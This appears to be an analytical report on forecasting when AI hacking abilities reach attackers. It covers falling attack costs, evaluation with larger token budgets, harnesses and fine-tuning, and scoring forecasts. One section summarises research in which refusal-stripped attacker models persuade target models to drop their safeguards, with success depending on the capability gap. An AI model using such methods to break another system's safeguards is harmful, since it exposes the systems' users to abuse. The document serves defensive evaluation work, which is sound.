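Each of Epoch AI's successful Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 in computing. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the price of the attack fell at that rate, its cost after *t* years would be

$1,000 × 13^(−*t*),

which is $277 after six months and $77 after twelve. Puri's slower estimate, of almost fourfold a year, takes about twice as long to reach the same prices.

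If the cost of the attack fell to $77, someone with very little money could afford it, and a criminal who still had $1,000 could pay for about 13 attacks.

Hacking may not follow the general rate of price decline, since even estimates of that rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that prices fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another estimate it cites is 24.5-fold for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for a harder set.

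| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | $556 | $310 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's general estimate, 2026 | $277 | $77 |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500, easier mathematics | $202 | $41 |
| 1,000-fold | the top of the range across performance levels | $32 | $1 |

AISI's comparison of costs on hacking tasks is more directly relevant, but it doesn't establish a yearly trend, because each estimate rests on only two prices. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about 2.5 times less than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 131 days earlier. If that rate continued for a year, costs would fall 12-fold, close to the figure of 13. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 45 times less than Opus 4.5, a model five months older, and continuing that rate for a year would give a fall of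 about 9,000-fold. Both comparisons mostly reflect a single switch from an expensive closed model to a cheap open-weight one, and an attacker who has already switched can't make the same saving again.

A benchmark question stays the same from year to year, but Mozilla keeps fixing the flaws that made the Firefox attack possible, so attacking next year's version could cost more even with a better model. Preparing the attack also takes skilled people, whose wages don't fall with the price of tokens. Some of the expected saving requires a new model that does the same work with less computing, so an attacker who keeps using GLM-5.3 benefits only from cheaper hardware and more efficient hosting.

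A reasonable report would therefore forecast that the attack will cost $40 to $560 after six to twelve months, and state that both ends of that range come from mathematics. A defender could then check whether any decision depends on where in that range the cost falls. Often none will, because a criminal who expects to steal $50,000 doesn't care whether the attack costs $40 or $560.

### Imitating next year's attacker today

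Once evaluators have a forecast, they need a model to test with. Next year's models aren't available yet, but evaluators can approximate them in several ways.

The simplest stand-in for an attacker's future model is a closed model that is already ahead of the open-weight ones. Evaluators should use a version without safeguards if the developer will provide one, as the two institutes did for the closed models they compared with Kimi K3. The attacker's model won't have working safeguards, so a test in which the model refuses tasks would understate what the attacker could do.

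However, testing a closed model can forecast attackers' capabilities only as far ahead as the lag. If the finding must hold for twelve months and the lag is 4 to 7 months, attackers at the end of that period will have roughly what the frontier reaches 5 to 8 months from now. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model at that level would handle tasks two to three times as long as today's best model can. The hospital study could use a closed model as a stand-in for the first few months of its year, but would need another method for the rest.

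Evaluators should also record exactly which version of a model they tested. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model, which became the first to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The model used to forecast attackers' capabilities had improved, though Anthropic had not announced a new one.

#### Larger budgets

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model may use on a task. Until late 2025 this made little difference in hacking tests, because models tended to get stuck and extra tokens only confused them further. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests with higher limits, in which AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and the security firm Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher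 than usual. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5 percent with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of five to six percentage points per doubling.

Evaluators can combine this with a price forecast to imitate a future attacker. If costs fall 13-fold in a year, an attacker with $1,000 next year can buy what costs $13,000 today. Evaluators can therefore spend $13,000 now to see what that attacker could do. Thirteen times the budget is 3.7 doublings, which in AISI's example would add about 20 points to the success rate. For a six-month forecast, evaluators would multiply the attacker's budget by 3.6.

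Today's attackers can already afford the large budgets in AISI's tests, though. A run with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so anyone with $1,000 can pay for dozens of them. An evaluator who stops at 2.5 million tokens is testing with less than present attackers can afford. The multiplier should start from what they can afford now.

Token limits can also distort the first term of the relation, the frontier date. Suppose the hospital attack would take an expert eight hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could complete tasks of roughly two hours with 80 percent reliability when they had 2.5 million tokens. Reaching eight hours would take two more doublings at 4.7 months each, so the frontier date would appear to be more than nine months away. With 50 million tokens, the same models reached about 14 hours, so the frontier had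 already passed the length of the hospital attack. An evaluator who used the smaller budget would forecast the frontier date more than nine months too late, before considering the lag.

AISI also found that progress over the previous year looked about 60 percent faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Running an old model for longer is therefore a poor substitute for using a new one.

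In a separate study of simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no particular technical ability from the operator. A forecast in which an unskilled attacker has more money should therefore include more attempts and longer ones.

Giving a model more tokens helps most when it can check its own work, for example by running the exploit it has just written. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model that AISI tried stopped improving within its usual token budget. A model advising on laboratory work also gets little such feedback, so evaluators probably can't imitate a future biological attacker by giving a current model more tokens. They would do better with a stronger model and human participants.

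Evaluators also need to know when to stop increasing the budget. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is very high on a tiny budget because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go into attempts that the model has already ruined. An attacker who cares about money would stop near the budget where this cost is lowest, while one who wants a particular hospital's records might spend well beyond that.

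#### Harnesses and worst-case fine-tuning

Improving the harness takes little effort and adds the equivalent of a few months of model progress, or at least it did for weaker models. AISI gave its models a tool that compressed the record of their earlier work so that they could keep track of a long attempt. Attackers will have tools like this for free. No harness has consistently performed best, so the hospital study should test at least two and report the better result.

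Fine-tuning a model during an evaluation can reveal abilities that a harness can't. Further training can add a lot to an open-weight model's hacking ability, though OpenAI's earlier experiment with gpt-oss might have suggested otherwise. Z.ai's post-training turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and by Z.ai's figures the number of ExploitGym tasks finished in two hours went from 29 to 105.

An evaluator with a modest budget could not have reproduced that in June. Evaluators should report how much fine-tuning they did. They should also assume that a company such as Z.ai can do far more and publish the weights, which criminals can then use without having the company's resources.

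An evaluator who combines these methods can easily count the same progress twice. Much of the 13-fold fall in price comes from better models, so using next year's likely model and also multiplying the budget by 13 simulates an attacker from some later year. That may still be a useful test of the worst case, provided it isn't presented as a twelve-month forecast.

### When the target improves as well

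When the system under attack is an AI model, the attacker may use another model to persuade it to drop its safeguards. The attacking and defending models both change over time. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and defending models. They first removed the attacking models' refusals, then measured how often each one got its target to comply with a harmful request.

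More capable models were better attackers, but their success depended on the gap in general ability between attacker and target. Attackers did well when they matched or exceeded the target's ability, and their success fell sharply once the target was ahead. Success follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against this gap, so improving the attacker's model matters most when the two are fairly evenly matched.

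A chatbot that a hospital installs and never updates will therefore get easier to attack each time someone publishes a stronger model, even if its safeguards worked when it was tested. A frontier model may stay harder to attack for as long as it is more capable than the models attackers use. Evaluators can use the curve to estimate when an old system's safeguards will become inadequate, by forecasting the attacker's ability and holding the target's constant.

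The estimate would be rough. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their ability predicted, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse. The best attacking model in the study was weak by current standards, so applying the curve today means extrapolating it a long way. The curve also doesn't apply to an attacker who has the target's weights and can train the refusals away.

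### Objections

A serious problem with these calculations is that the lags and rates are unstable. AISI had to substantially revise its estimates of both the lag and the doubling time within a year. Pilz and colleagues note that better algorithms usually arrive as separate innovations rather than as a smooth improvement, so there is no reason to expect the lags and rates to be steady in future.

That is a good argument against forecasting a single date or forecasting five years ahead, but a weaker one against using a wide range for the next year. If a hospital needs four months to fix its software and the lag is between 3 and 10 months, it should start now, wherever in that range the lag falls. A forecast is less useful when only some of the dates in its range call for action, and the hospital then has to rely on review triggers instead. Assuming no change at all has done worse than any of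 these ranges.

Another objection is that attackers don't necessarily use a capability just because models have it. Given what Lukošiūtė and Swanda found about phishing, a forecaster who inferred that phishing would surge in 2023 because models could write phishing emails would have been badly wrong.

The access relation estimates when an attack becomes possible, not whether anyone will carry it out. Defenders need that date because they have to finish preparing before the first attack. But when they decide how much to spend, they should forecast use separately. Suppose there is an estimated 80 percent chance that a downloadable model will write the hospital attack within a year, and a 10 percent chance that somebody will then use it against a given hospital. That hospital's risk is 8 percent. Quoting only the 80 percent would exaggerate the risk, while relying on the absence of attacks today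 would lead the hospital to underestimate it.

If evaluators assume that every attacker will soon have everything, every defence looks useless and the test is uninformative. Some evaluations drift in this direction because evaluators can always add another thousand attempts. The method avoids this by specifying the attacker's resources and the date. A defence that "fails against an attacker with $1,000 in April 2027" may still work until then, which may give the supplier enough time to finish a fix.

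Defenders benefit from the same progress as attackers, so a fair forecast also updates its assumptions about the defender, but only to include what the defender will actually have. For the small hospital, that may be one software update and no AI.

Some defences hardly depend on how capable the attacker's model is. A backup disconnected from the network survives even a much better hacking agent, and an update that removes a flaw protects everyone who installs it from attacks on that flaw. No one was watching for intruders on AISI's simulated networks, so even a model that completes all 32 steps might fail on a network that someone is monitoring. Testing against a forecast attacker helps to separate defences like these from ones that worked only because attackers were still weak.

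### Scoring the forecasts

Authors who publish forecasts should check how accurate their forecasts are. They can only do that if they write down beforehand the test, the score that counts as success, the deadline and who decides the result. For example, they could check "An open-weight model will run arbitrary code on at least 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, in a test by CAISI, before 7 November", but "Mythos-level models will be widely available" is too vague to check.

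Forecasters commonly grade yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

Ranges need a different rule, because a forecaster could be right every time by making them enormous. The interval score starts with the width of the range and adds a penalty for missing it. For a range that should contain the answer 80 percent of the time, the penalty is ten times the distance of the miss. Here is how several forecasts of an open-weight match for Mythos Preview would have done, measured in months, if GLM-5.3's release on 28 August counts as the answer:

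| Forecast | Range | Width | Missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months after 7 April | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 to 10 months after 7 April | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 | 4 | 1.3 | 17 |
| Any time in the two years after 7 April | to April 2028 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 22 May | late November 2026 to late May 2027 | 6 | 2.8 | 34 |

The table is unfair to Cheng and colleagues. They made the only real forecast in it, and they never gave it an 80 percent chance. Someone who already knew the answer calculated the others. The table does show how much a confident miss lowers a score, since an uninformed guess that allowed two years would have scored better.

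Forecasters can test the method on older cases while they wait for new ones. Applying AISI's 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months to Opus 4.6 gives a predicted match between 5 August and 5 December 2026. GLM-5.2 matched it on short hacking tasks on 16 June, seven weeks before that range began. For Opus 4.5, the same lag gives a range of late May to late September, and GLM-5.2 matched that model on the simulated network well within it. The one miss and one hit both come from a single release, so they aren't independent and are only a weak test of the method.

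It also helps to score each term separately. If the frontier reaches a capability three months late and the open-weight lag is three months shorter than expected, the two errors cancel and the access date is right by accident. Someone who checks only the final date will trust the method too much.

Forecasts can also change what happens. If a developer reads that its next release will give criminals a working attack and decides to withhold the weights, the forecast will score badly because it helped prevent the outcome it predicted. Forecasters can partly avoid this by stating the condition ("if Z.ai publishes the weights") and leaving the question unscored when the condition fails. They should not altogether drop cases where a forecast may have changed the outcome, because they could then excuse any wrong forecast as a successful warning.
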